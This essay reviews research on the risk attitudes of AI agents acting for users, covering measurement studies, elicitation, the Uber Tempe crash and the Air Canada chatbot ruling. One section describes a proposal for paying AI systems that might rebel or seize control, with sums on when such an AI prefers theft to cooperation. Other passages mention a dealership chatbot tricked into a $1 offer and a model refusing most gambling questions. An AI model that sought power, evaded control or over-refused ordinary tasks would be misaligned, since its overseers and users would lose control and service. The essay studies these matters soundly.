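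One way to decide is to look at the gamble each affected person faces. In the rescue case, suppose the first accident has one victim who might be saved and the second has three. A resident equally likely to be any of the four would have a 25% chance of rescue under the cautious policy and a 37.5% chance under the risky one. Because she either lives or dies, with no outcome in between, she should prefer the higher chance however cautious she is. The residents therefore have no reason to want the coordinator to be cautious.

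The cautious users in the betting case can get a middling result by keeping their money. Taking the bets makes each of them worse off by her own standards, so the near-certain total is a poor reason to take a large bet on behalf of any of them. The developer's view therefore suits agents that serve the public, and the user's view suits agents that handle one person's money or plans. A car serves its passenger but also endangers other people, so it might follow a common standard in emergencies and let the passenger choose how early to leave for the airport.

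Thoma also thinks the moral proxy problem threatens the idea of sharing responsibility between developers and users. It seems unfair to blame developers for extra deaths if they built cautious cars because individual users would want them, or to blame a user for a loss from a risk that made sense only across 10,000 users. Clatterbuck and colleagues could reply that the user chose the tool knowing how it behaved. Thoma grants that users may know how a tool behaves, but finds it natural for them to resist responsibility for a design that makes sense only for the public as a whole.

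Compensation can remove some of the unfairness, and it changes the bet. If each winner pays $50 to a loser, users end up with either $150 or −$50, and the cautious user is indifferent between betting and keeping her money. If each winner pays $100, nobody loses anything and the bet is worth $25 to her. If the users share all gains and losses, each of them gets close to $50, and she should accept gladly. A developer who can run such a pool may therefore take the average view on behalf of cautious users without overriding their attitudes.

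Bold users might object, because the original bet is worth about $112 to someone with r(p) = √p and full sharing would reduce that to about $50. They should be able to opt out or join a pool with smaller payments. A pool can't undo a death in a crash, and it would be hard to run if users could hide their winnings. Thoma mentions Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin's related proposal to hold all users of self-driving cars collectively responsible for crashes, because luck partly determines whose car ends up in a dangerous situation.

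### How AI agents differ from human ones

Both models are based on how people act for one another, but AI agents differ from human agents in ways that affect the choice between the models. The most obvious difference is that one AI design may serve millions of people. This makes disclosure more useful, because a single set of tests covers every user and a regulator has only a few designs to inspect. Scale is also a reason not to give everyone the same fixed attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a few companies could make decisions that millions of people used to make for themselves, with little democratic oversight. Either a good menu of tools or accurate copying of each user's attitude would preserve more variety.

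Widely used agents can also affect people who never use them. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if many agents are much bolder than the average person, they may drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risk to compete. They compare this with traffic in Chicago, which sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit, so careful drivers have to speed to keep up. Copying users' attitudes to risk would help, since most people are fairly cautious.

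A second difference is that AI agents built on the same design may make the same mistake at the same time. Human advisers can follow trends too, but they rarely all act within seconds of one another. If every agent in the betting example backed the same company, the users would together gain $2 million or lose $1 million, with equal chances. A developer with r(p) = p² would value that at −$250,000, the sum of the bets' values to the cautious users. If the users lost, there would also be no winners to compensate them.

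With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two users' bets (0 means they are independent and 1 means they always win or lose together), the standard deviation of the total rises from $15,000 to about $475,000, almost as much as the average gain. The developer's argument for risk neutrality therefore depends heavily on the bets being independent. A user can't see how many other agents are making the same bet, so neither copying her attitude to risk nor publishing one agent's past results would protect her. Correlated errors are a reason for the developer or a regulator to set limits for all the agents together.

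AI agents also have no licence or livelihood to lose. A lawyer who ignores a client's instructions risks her career, and that threat helps make professional rules effective. Software can't be deterred in this way, so the penalty has to fall on the company that builds or runs it. This strengthens the case for a clear division of responsibility, whichever model the developer adopts. An AI agent also has no personal reason to be defensively cautious or chase commissions, but its developer may design it to serve the company's interests, as Schwab did with its automated adviser's handling of clients' cash.

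Bovens holds that a human agent's feelings about losing a gamble for someone else can justify extra caution. The same case is hard to make for an AI agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers' own attitudes deserve some respect, because developers share the blame and the legal costs when an agent causes harm. That is a good reason for developers to forbid certain risks, but a weaker reason for them to decide how cautious the agent should be within those limits, where the user bears most of the loss.

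AI agents may be easier to calibrate than human advisers, and this difference favours the proxy model more than any other. Retraining thousands of human advisers, like those in the Canadian study, to set their own habits aside would be expensive, but a developer may be able to change an AI agent's attitude to risk with a sentence. *AlphaAgents* (2025) describes investment agents that were given their risk tolerance as a written instruction. When told to be risk-averse, one agent recommended selling a company's shares because their price was volatile. When told to be risk-neutral, it recommended buying them.

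If this worked reliably, it would be hard to justify giving a cautious user a bold agent for important decisions about her own money. But the instructions in *AlphaAgents* were not precise enough to produce three distinct attitudes. The risk-seeking agent gave almost the same answers as the risk-neutral one, and the researchers left its answers out of the final evaluation. A menu can have the same problem if its options differ only in name. Mikaelson and colleagues, who include Clatterbuck, have since measured the attitudes of existing models to help users choose one. They found that most newer models are close to risk-neutral, except Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

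## What risk attitudes AI models have, and whether users can set them

A developer can give an AI agent its user's attitude to risk, or publish the agent's attitude so that users can choose between agents. Either approach works only if the attitude stays the same from one task to the next. In a preprint of November 2026, Mikaelson and colleagues tested how steady these attitudes are in nine large language models, the software that AI agents run on. The models ranged from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

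### Measuring a model's certainty equivalent

In the basic test, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and a gamble that gives a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise none. The tokens have no use outside the game. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15, and the model faces each amount 50 times. The researchers fit a curve to its answers to find its certainty equivalent for the gamble, which is the sure amount at which it would pick each option half the time.

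The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 because the sure amounts rise one token at a time. A model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens but accepts a sure 10, which equals the gamble's average value, switches somewhere between 9 and 10. Lower scores mean more caution. A person with r(p) = p² would value the gamble at 5 tokens.

OpenAI's full-size models have become less cautious over time. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. The scores of its smaller models changed less steadily but ended up within half a token of risk neutrality.

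Mikaelson and colleagues also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the question and the order of the options. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 gave almost the same answers every time, but Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. The preprint describes Opus 5 as the most stable of these four models. This must be a slip, because the "stability" figures in the preprint's table measure how much the answers vary, and Opus 5 has the highest figures.

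The steadier models are probably steadier because they calculate the average payoff and follow it, which gives the same answer however someone phrases the question. Older GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they could see the options side by side or reason before answering, both of which make the average easier to calculate.

Older models more often chose the option with the lower average because of the story around the gamble. Inability to calculate doesn't explain these choices, since most of the older models stated an average in at least 93% of the replies in which they made them. GPT-4o ignored the story altogether in 35% of the replies in which it chose the higher average, and GPT-5.6 did so in 93%. This makes the newer model's attitude easy to disclose, but the agent may ignore a user's situation even when it calls for caution.

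Some models have not moved in this direction. Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 are more cautious than their predecessors when given bare numbers, and Opus 5 is clearly more cautious than the other leading models across the whole set of tests.

### Higher stakes and realistic choices

A model that is steady when the wording changes can still become more risk-averse when more money is at stake. In another test, the gamble had equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its average, and the average rose from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of the average to avoid the gamble at $10, and 24% at $10 million. If each dollar counts equally, the weight it gave to a 50% chance of the higher payout fell from 0.40 to 0.26, close to the 0.25 of someone with r(p) = p². Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-5.6 went from zero to about 8%. Only the two smaller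 open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

A model that grows more cautious with larger sums may suit many users, since people tend to do the same and most of them value a second $10 million less than the first. But a small trial of such a model is misleading. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model with a little money, likes the results and hands over the whole portfolio, then finds the model too cautious with the larger sum. A developer could avoid this by publishing the model's risk attitude for stakes of several sizes.

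The researchers also wrote thirteen realistic scenarios. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most of them, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. Almost all the popular models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini, were cautious in one scenario, where the model manages a pension fund for teachers. It must choose between an index fund with a certain return and a growth fund that is equally likely to return 12% or 2% a year for a decade.

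The index fund, with a guaranteed return of 6%, would multiply the teachers' savings by 1.79. The growth fund had an equal chance of multiplying them by 3.11 or 1.22, an average of 2.16. A person who valued every dollar equally would choose the index fund only if she gave the 50% chance of the better result a weight below about 0.30. Opus 5 did these sums, noted that the growth fund had the higher average, and still chose the index fund. It explained that teachers could not easily absorb a loss late in life, that they had not consented to the gamble, and that a prudent investor would not put everything into one such fund.

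These are reasons a trustee would give, and they concern the teachers' risk capacity and the fund's purpose more than anyone's attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice. If it is the cause here, a user who told Opus 5 that she was bold might still get cautious investments, because being bold would not mean she could afford the loss.

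Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question about gambling with its own tokens and 69% of those about a person's tokens, whereas Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 questions. A refusal doesn't show how the model would weigh the two options, although the preprint describes the refusals as extreme risk aversion. The wording may have triggered many of them. In one scenario, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The researchers left Opus 5.5 out of their analysis, so its attitude to risk remains unknown.

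All of these gambles had even odds, so the results don't show how a model treats a 1% chance of disaster. The gambles were also hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences do not correlate strongly with how the models act as agents.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) found more consistency across tasks. The researchers had six models and 100 people steer a drone, assess patients in an emergency department and invest money. Participants first rated how dangerous the situation was, from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels from cautious to bold. This distinguishes an agent that misjudges the danger from one that recognizes it and accepts it.

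Five of the six models kept almost the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks without Grok 4, but when they include it, the drone ranking has no reliable relationship to the other two. With only six models, dropping the one that doesn't fit after seeing the results makes the agreement look stronger than it is.

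The two studies are compatible, because models can all grow more cautious as the stakes rise and still rank in the same order of caution. A developer might therefore be able to truthfully tell users that one of its agents is more cautious than another, even if no single number describes either agent's risk attitude in every task, and that would be enough to offer a simple menu of agents. But Sun and colleagues also found that the models' attitudes covered a much narrower range than people's, so very cautious and very bold users might not find a good match among existing models.

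### Choosing for a person, another AI or itself

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. In some questions the model chose for itself, and in others it chose for a person or another AI, whose preferences it had to estimate. The table shows the certainty equivalents, where about 9.5 again means risk-neutral.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
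| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

Five models reliably treated recipients differently, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 would each give up about a fifth of the gamble's average payoff to avoid risk for that person. Opus 5 was more cautious with its own tokens than with another AI's, while Kimi and Llama took more risk with their own.

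The other four models chose much the same for everyone. In Thoma's terms, they behaved as if following the required rule, with risk neutrality as the standard, although their instructions were to defer. Most people are risk-averse, so assuming that an unknown person is risk-neutral probably overestimates their willingness to take risks. But worthless tokens are a weak test of this, because even a cautious person has little reason to worry about losing them.

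When each token was worth $10 to the person, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek and Gemini became more cautious, Gemini by 0.67 tokens. Kimi became slightly less cautious. GPT-5.6 gave the same answers for every recipient and reward.

The model knew nothing about the person it was choosing for, so these results show its default and not how well it would match a particular user. The default matters because many users will never tell an agent how they feel about risk. A developer who tested a model only on choices it makes for itself would give those users the wrong figure for Opus 5, Kimi or GLM.

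### Whether safety training makes models cautious

Sun and colleagues suggest that the models' narrow range of risk attitudes comes from alignment training, in which developers use human feedback to make a model helpful and safe. They think it averages over many people's preferences and gives the model a middling attitude. They did not compare any model before and after this training, so they can't rule out other causes, such as the text that all these models learned from.

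Safety training may also make models too cautious in their advice. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that chatbots' "better safe than sorry" answers to health questions can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. An anxious user told to keep checking for symptoms may check compulsively or see doctors unnecessarily. The researchers suspect that some of this caution protects the developer from liability more than it protects the user.

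Their evidence is limited to 21 questions and three chatbots, and one author labelled the answers. When a second person labelled a sample, the two agreed only moderately. Guo and colleagues also cite research by Shumiao Ouyang and others suggesting that ethical training can suppress economically valuable risk-taking, but they did not compare models before and after training themselves.

The recent trend is hard to explain by safety training alone. If safety training made models cautious, we would expect newer models to be more cautious, but most model families in Mikaelson and colleagues' study have moved towards risk neutrality. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which come from the same company, also differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the situation. Particular training choices may matter more than the amount of training.

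### Showing an agent what to do, or telling it

A model that could adopt any attitude to risk would still have to find out its user's attitude. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways for users to convey it. They had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The agents' choices could determine the participants' bonuses, so people had a reason to write clearly.

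Participants then made 13 new choices, and the researchers checked how many the agents predicted correctly. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and differed only in the information they had about the person.

| What the prediction used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
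| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The agent that saw a person's choices did only 3 percentage points better than the one that read her instructions. Two choices could be as useful as the instructions if they came from harder questions. Choices on two easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payoff, gave the agent too little information.

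Most of the gap seems to arise because people find it hard to put their attitude to risk into words. People wrote 239 characters on average and often used words such as "highest" and "chance". The AI's descriptions ran to 1,546 characters and referred much more often to expected value. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent the AI's description instead of the person's own, its predictions were about as good as those based on the choices.

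Some of the questions tested for patterns like the one in Allais's example. Participants who showed none of these patterns conveyed their preferences about equally well through instructions and through choices. Each pattern a participant showed lowered the accuracy of predictions from her instructions by about 4.1 percentage points, and of predictions from her choices by 2.6. The people whose choices depart furthest from averages therefore have the most to gain from showing an agent what they would do. A risk-neutral default is also likely to suit them poorly.

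Even with all 13 choices, the agent mispredicted 26% of people's answers, but some of those errors may reflect inconsistency in the answers. People sometimes answer the same question differently when they see it again, especially if the options are close. Suppose a person picks her usual option 80% of the time in the 11 harder questions. If she answered one of them twice, her answers would match only 68% of the time. An agent that knew her perfectly would always predict her usual option and be right 80% of the time. Including the two easy questions, where the agent that saw people's choices was right 99% of the time, the best possible score would be about 83%, 9 points above the agent's 74%.

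If she never varied, all 26 points would be the agent's mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because no new question exactly repeated an old one. The match rate also doesn't measure how much a person loses from the mistakes. Someone loses little from a wrong choice between two lotteries of almost equal value, and most errors occurred in the harder questions. The agent that relied on written instructions also got 5% of the easy questions wrong, compared with 1% for the agent that saw the choices, and those errors may have caused larger losses.

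Participants could also choose which agent acted for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is not reliably better than chance. Most people chose the agent they thought was at least as good, so the problem was mistaken beliefs about the agents. This weakens the case for treating a user's choice of agent as evidence that the agent suits her. The experiment did not tell people how well each agent had predicted their choices before they picked one, which would have been a better test of disclosure.

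Users can also give an agent both instructions and a record of their choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, a Claude agent followed the instructions 67% of the time, and an agent using GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A human agent would normally have to follow a clear instruction over a guess from past behaviour. A user who has told her AI agent to be bold would want to know whether it might act on her past cautious choices instead.

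### Lotteries, self-reports and stereotypes

Clatterbuck and colleagues argued in 2024 that choices between lotteries are an unreliable measure of people's attitudes to risk, and that broad self-reports are better. Frey's comparison of the two kinds of measure supports this view, but Ellis and Huang's results appear to contradict it.

The two findings concern different questions. Ellis and Huang used lottery choices to predict more lottery choices in the same session, which gave the choices an obvious advantage over written rules. They didn't test whether either method could predict how someone would invest her savings or how early she would leave for the airport. Their participants also had to write rules for picking lotteries, which is harder than rating one's general willingness to take risks. The newer study therefore weakens the case for relying on words alone when an agent can observe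 a few relevant choices, but it doesn't refute the older argument.

An agent could combine the methods by starting with a broad self-report, asking the user to make a few difficult choices of the kind it will face, and then writing a description of her attitude for her to correct. Ellis and Huang's results suggest that such a description would lose little of the information in her choices. Correcting it would also let her reject habits she dislikes, which an agent that only copied her behaviour would reproduce. As with financial advisers' questionnaires, the agent would need to ask separately what she can afford to lose.

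Guessing a user's attitude to risk from age or gender is easier but much less reliable. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models descriptions of 400 people, evenly divided by gender and aged 20 to 60. One model, Llama 3 8B, classified 44% of the men as risk-loving but only 4% of the women. It also invested more of the men's money in stocks. But when it chose between gambles in the role of each person, its measured attitude to risk was almost the same for men and women.

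So a model can label someone cautious and then fail to act on the label. Liu and colleagues report that further training made the models' choices fit the characters better. But another AI had invented the characters, so none had a real attitude to risk. The training relied on the models' own labels, so a model could improve by applying its stereotypes more consistently, which would make a bold woman more likely to get a timid agent. These models are also small and old by current standards, and newer ones may do better.

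### An AI's attitude to its own gains

An AI system may have one attitude to risk with a user's money and another with what it could gain for itself. Some researchers want AI systems to be cautious about their own gains for safety reasons, whatever users prefer. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) consider future systems that have goals their developers did not intend and might try to escape human control. They propose paying such systems to cooperate, which would be affordable only if the systems were risk-averse about their own resources.

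Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it control of the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it is risk-neutral about resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training it to value wealth of w dollars roughly according to this curve:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The curve rises quickly and then flattens just below 1, so the rebellion is worth at most 0.5. If people offer x dollars for cooperation and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance they will pay, cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is about $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

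Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that no payment will be enough if an AI is more confident that it can seize power than that anyone will pay it. Too much caution is also dangerous. An AI with the curve above would rather cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 than steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. If the 0.01 in the curve were 0.1, it would prefer the theft, because the $10 would be almost certain and the extra value of the larger sum wouldn't make up for the lower odds.

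This kind of caution need not affect how the AI treats a user's money. Thornley and MacAskill say the right payment scheme can make it take whatever risks the user wants, much as a hedge fund uses bonuses to make cautious traders bolder. Suppose the AI can gain $500 for a user for certain or toss a coin for $1,000. A 10% commission would give it either a sure $50 or an even chance of $100. It values that chance at about $38, so it would take the sure $50. If it instead earned $29 when the user gained $500 and $69 when the user gained $1,000, it would be indifferent between the two options, as a risk-neutral user would be. As with fund managers, though, payment can't reproduce every attitude to risk.

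In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, several models already have different attitudes to risk when acting for themselves and when acting for a person. The difference is clearest in Kimi K3, which is close to neutral for itself and cautious for a person. Training may not preserve this difference. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to behave as if they had read a description of a character that is risk-averse about its own resources. The description used the same curve as Thornley and MacAskill's example.

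The training made the models more cautious about their own money, but it worked much better on two Gemma models than on two Qwen models. In the Gemma models, the caution spread strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about lives and a user's money. One Gemma model became too cautious in every close call the researchers tested. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended.

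A developer who trains an agent to be timid about seeking power might also make it timid with a user's savings. This might be harmless or even welcome for a cautious user, but the agent could be too timid for a bold one. The developer would have to test the agent's attitudes to the two kinds of risk separately after training.

Dhoot and colleagues also put the description directly into the models' instructions, without any training, and all four models followed it about equally well. A detailed description with a numerical target may therefore set an agent's attitude where a label like "risk-seeking" fails, as it did in the *AlphaAgents* experiment. However, the descriptions in this study concerned the AI's own resources, so researchers still need to test whether a user can control the risks an agent takes with her money in the same way.

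## Uber's test car and Air Canada's chatbot: responsibility badly divided

A developer who can't give an AI system the same attitude to risk as each user can instead tell people how the system behaves and settle in advance who is responsible for what. This arrangement fails if it leaves a risk with someone who can do little about it. Uber relied on a test driver to prevent crashes that its self-driving software couldn't avoid, and Air Canada tried to make a passenger pay for its chatbot's mistake.

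### The last six seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

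| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking for one second | |
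| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although drivers often encountered them on test routes and Uber trained its drivers to watch for them.

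The one-second delay gave the software time to check that a hazard was real and gave the driver time to take over, but the software did not alert the driver to it. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash within its braking limits. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Vasquez took about a second to react after she looked up, so even if the alert had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, she would have had almost no time to act on it. She could have prevented the crash only if she had already been watching the road. The NTSB estimates that she would then have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

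### The safeguards that Uber removed

Uber said it delayed braking because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. It had some grounds for concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking.

The delay made a fairly common, minor accident less likely and a rare, terrible one more likely. Uber may have had a bold attitude to risk, or it may have believed its drivers would nearly always be watching. We can't tell which from the design of the software, but either way Herzberg had no say in the choice.

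Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

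Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver to record unusual events. Uber then gave drivers a tablet that made recording easier, and it removed the second employee, which let it put more cars on the road. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

### What the driver knew

Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had supervised the same route 73 times. Uber's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands and foot close to the controls, and take over in an emergency. They also banned phone use while driving.

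Accounts differ on what she was looking at before the crash. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its records show she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Her account with a video service streamed a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

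Clatterbuck and colleagues, drawing on a later magazine investigation, add that Vasquez says Uber told her to monitor the work messages continuously. Uber says she was supposed to read them only when she wasn't driving. Vasquez also says she believed an automatic braking system was on. If she did believe this, she underestimated the danger of looking away. However, the NTSB found that she understood how the automated system worked and ruled out her knowledge of it as a factor in the crash.

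### Cause, fault and punishment

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of drivers and lack of protection against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop paying close attention to a machine that rarely fails). It traced these company failings to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit, which had no safety division or formal safety plan. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's light oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

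Vasquez looked down repeatedly, for 34% of the time the car was moving and once for 26.5 seconds. A camera inside the car recorded her, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her footage before the crash. Uber knew its drivers could be distracted, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule in the previous year.

The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal fault. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", according to NHPR. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

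Her plea is weak evidence that she accepted most of the responsibility, because she was choosing a certain result over a trial that could have gone much worse. Clatterbuck and colleagues think a conviction for negligent homicide would probably have sent her to prison.

### When a supervisor can fairly answer for a risk

A person can fairly be held responsible for a risk only if she knows her role and has the time and information to carry it out. Vasquez knew she had to watch the road and had a clear view of it, so it is fair to hold her responsible if she was watching a television show instead. It is much less fair to hold her responsible for the missing second employee, the disabled automatic braking or an alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact.

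People must also be able to keep performing the role they are given. Uber asked drivers to stay alert for hours in case of a rare failure. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at this, and that they get worse as the machine gets more reliable. A company that tests self-driving cars should know how quickly a driver's attention will fade, though the driver may not.

Uber's changes after the crash show how much more control it had over the risk than Vasquez did. When it resumed testing on public roads nine months later, it had put a second person back in each car and fitted cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its revised software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

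Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from the crash that an AI agent should check from time to time that its user is still supervising it, and give her reasonable time to step in when it needs her to. They warn that developers may be tempted to avoid legal liability by asking users to approve a plan at the last second, and argue that such approval isn't a real endorsement.

Suppose an AI agent asks the 63-year-old client with the mortgage to approve moving her savings into stocks one minute before the market closes. She knows it is her decision, but she has no time to work out whether she could still pay off the mortgage after a crash. Asking her about every trade wouldn't solve this, because after approving 200 harmless trades she may well approve the next one without reading it. The agent would protect her better by asking only about trades that could leave her short of money, and by asking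 early enough for her to think.

### Whether anyone is responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous machines can leave a responsibility gap, with nobody to answer for what they do. Nyholm replies that responsibility lies with the people who act together with the machine, which fits the Tempe crash. The software was driving, but Uber's engineers had decided when it would brake, Uber's managers had decided how many people would supervise it, and Vasquez was supposed to take over.

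Nyholm's answer shows that somebody is responsible, but one objection is that several people's partial responsibility may not add up to enough. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a definition by Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, under which a responsibility gap also exists if each person involved is less accountable than the outcome seems to call for. A pedestrian's death seems to call for somebody to be fully accountable. Yet Vasquez had a job that people do badly, an engineer who delayed the braking may have expected two people in the car, and a manager who removed one of them may have relied on the engineers.

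The law can partly close this kind of gap by making a company liable for the whole loss, without first deciding how much each employee contributed. This works best when money can repair the harm, as it could for a passenger who overpaid for a flight.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt booked return flights between Vancouver and Toronto for about C$1,630 and applied within days. Air Canada refused, because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

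In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled for Moffatt. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

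Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

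The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case poorly. But the ruling divided responsibility sensibly, because the airline could test and correct the chatbot, while Moffatt couldn't tell that the answer was wrong.

A user who knows that a chatbot's answer is wrong has a much weaker claim. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a customer who tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering him a new car for $1. The dealership did not have to honour the offer, and the company that designed the chatbot accepted responsibility for the flaw. Unlike Moffatt, the customer could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the answer.

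### Whether a disclaimer would have helped

A disclaimer that the chatbot's information might not be accurate might not have protected Air Canada from liability, though Clatterbuck and colleagues think it probably would have. To win, Moffatt had to show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot, and a warning would have made that harder. But the link to the correct policy didn't outweigh the chatbot's specific answer, which included a 90-day deadline, and a vague warning might not have either. Air Canada would have had a better chance with a message telling passengers that the chatbot couldn't confirm refund rules and that they should read the policy before booking.

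The Civil Resolution Tribunal also did not decide whether a contract could have protected Air Canada. The airline claimed that its terms excluded liability but never produced them, so the tribunal could not assess them.

Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a disclaimer would also have reduced customers' trust in the airline. People use a chatbot to avoid searching the website, so it saves them little effort if they have to check every answer.

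A published error rate would be more useful than a general warning. Suppose the chatbot gives 1 passenger in 50 a wrong answer that costs $650, and checking the answer takes $20 worth of a passenger's time. Relying on the chatbot costs $13 on average, so a risk-neutral passenger would not check. For a passenger with r(p) = p², relying on it is as bad as losing about $26 for certain, so she would check. Neither passenger could make this comparison from a warning that answers "may not be accurate". Air Canada, by contrast, could correct the answer once for all passengers.

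## AI agents that spend money: mandates, approvals and liability

An AI agent that can pay for things can cost its user money even when it makes no mistake. Suppose a traveller lets an agent spend up to $400 on a flight, and it buys a cheap ticket with a tight connection, which she misses. The agent stayed within her limit, so whether she has grounds for complaint depends on what else she agreed to.

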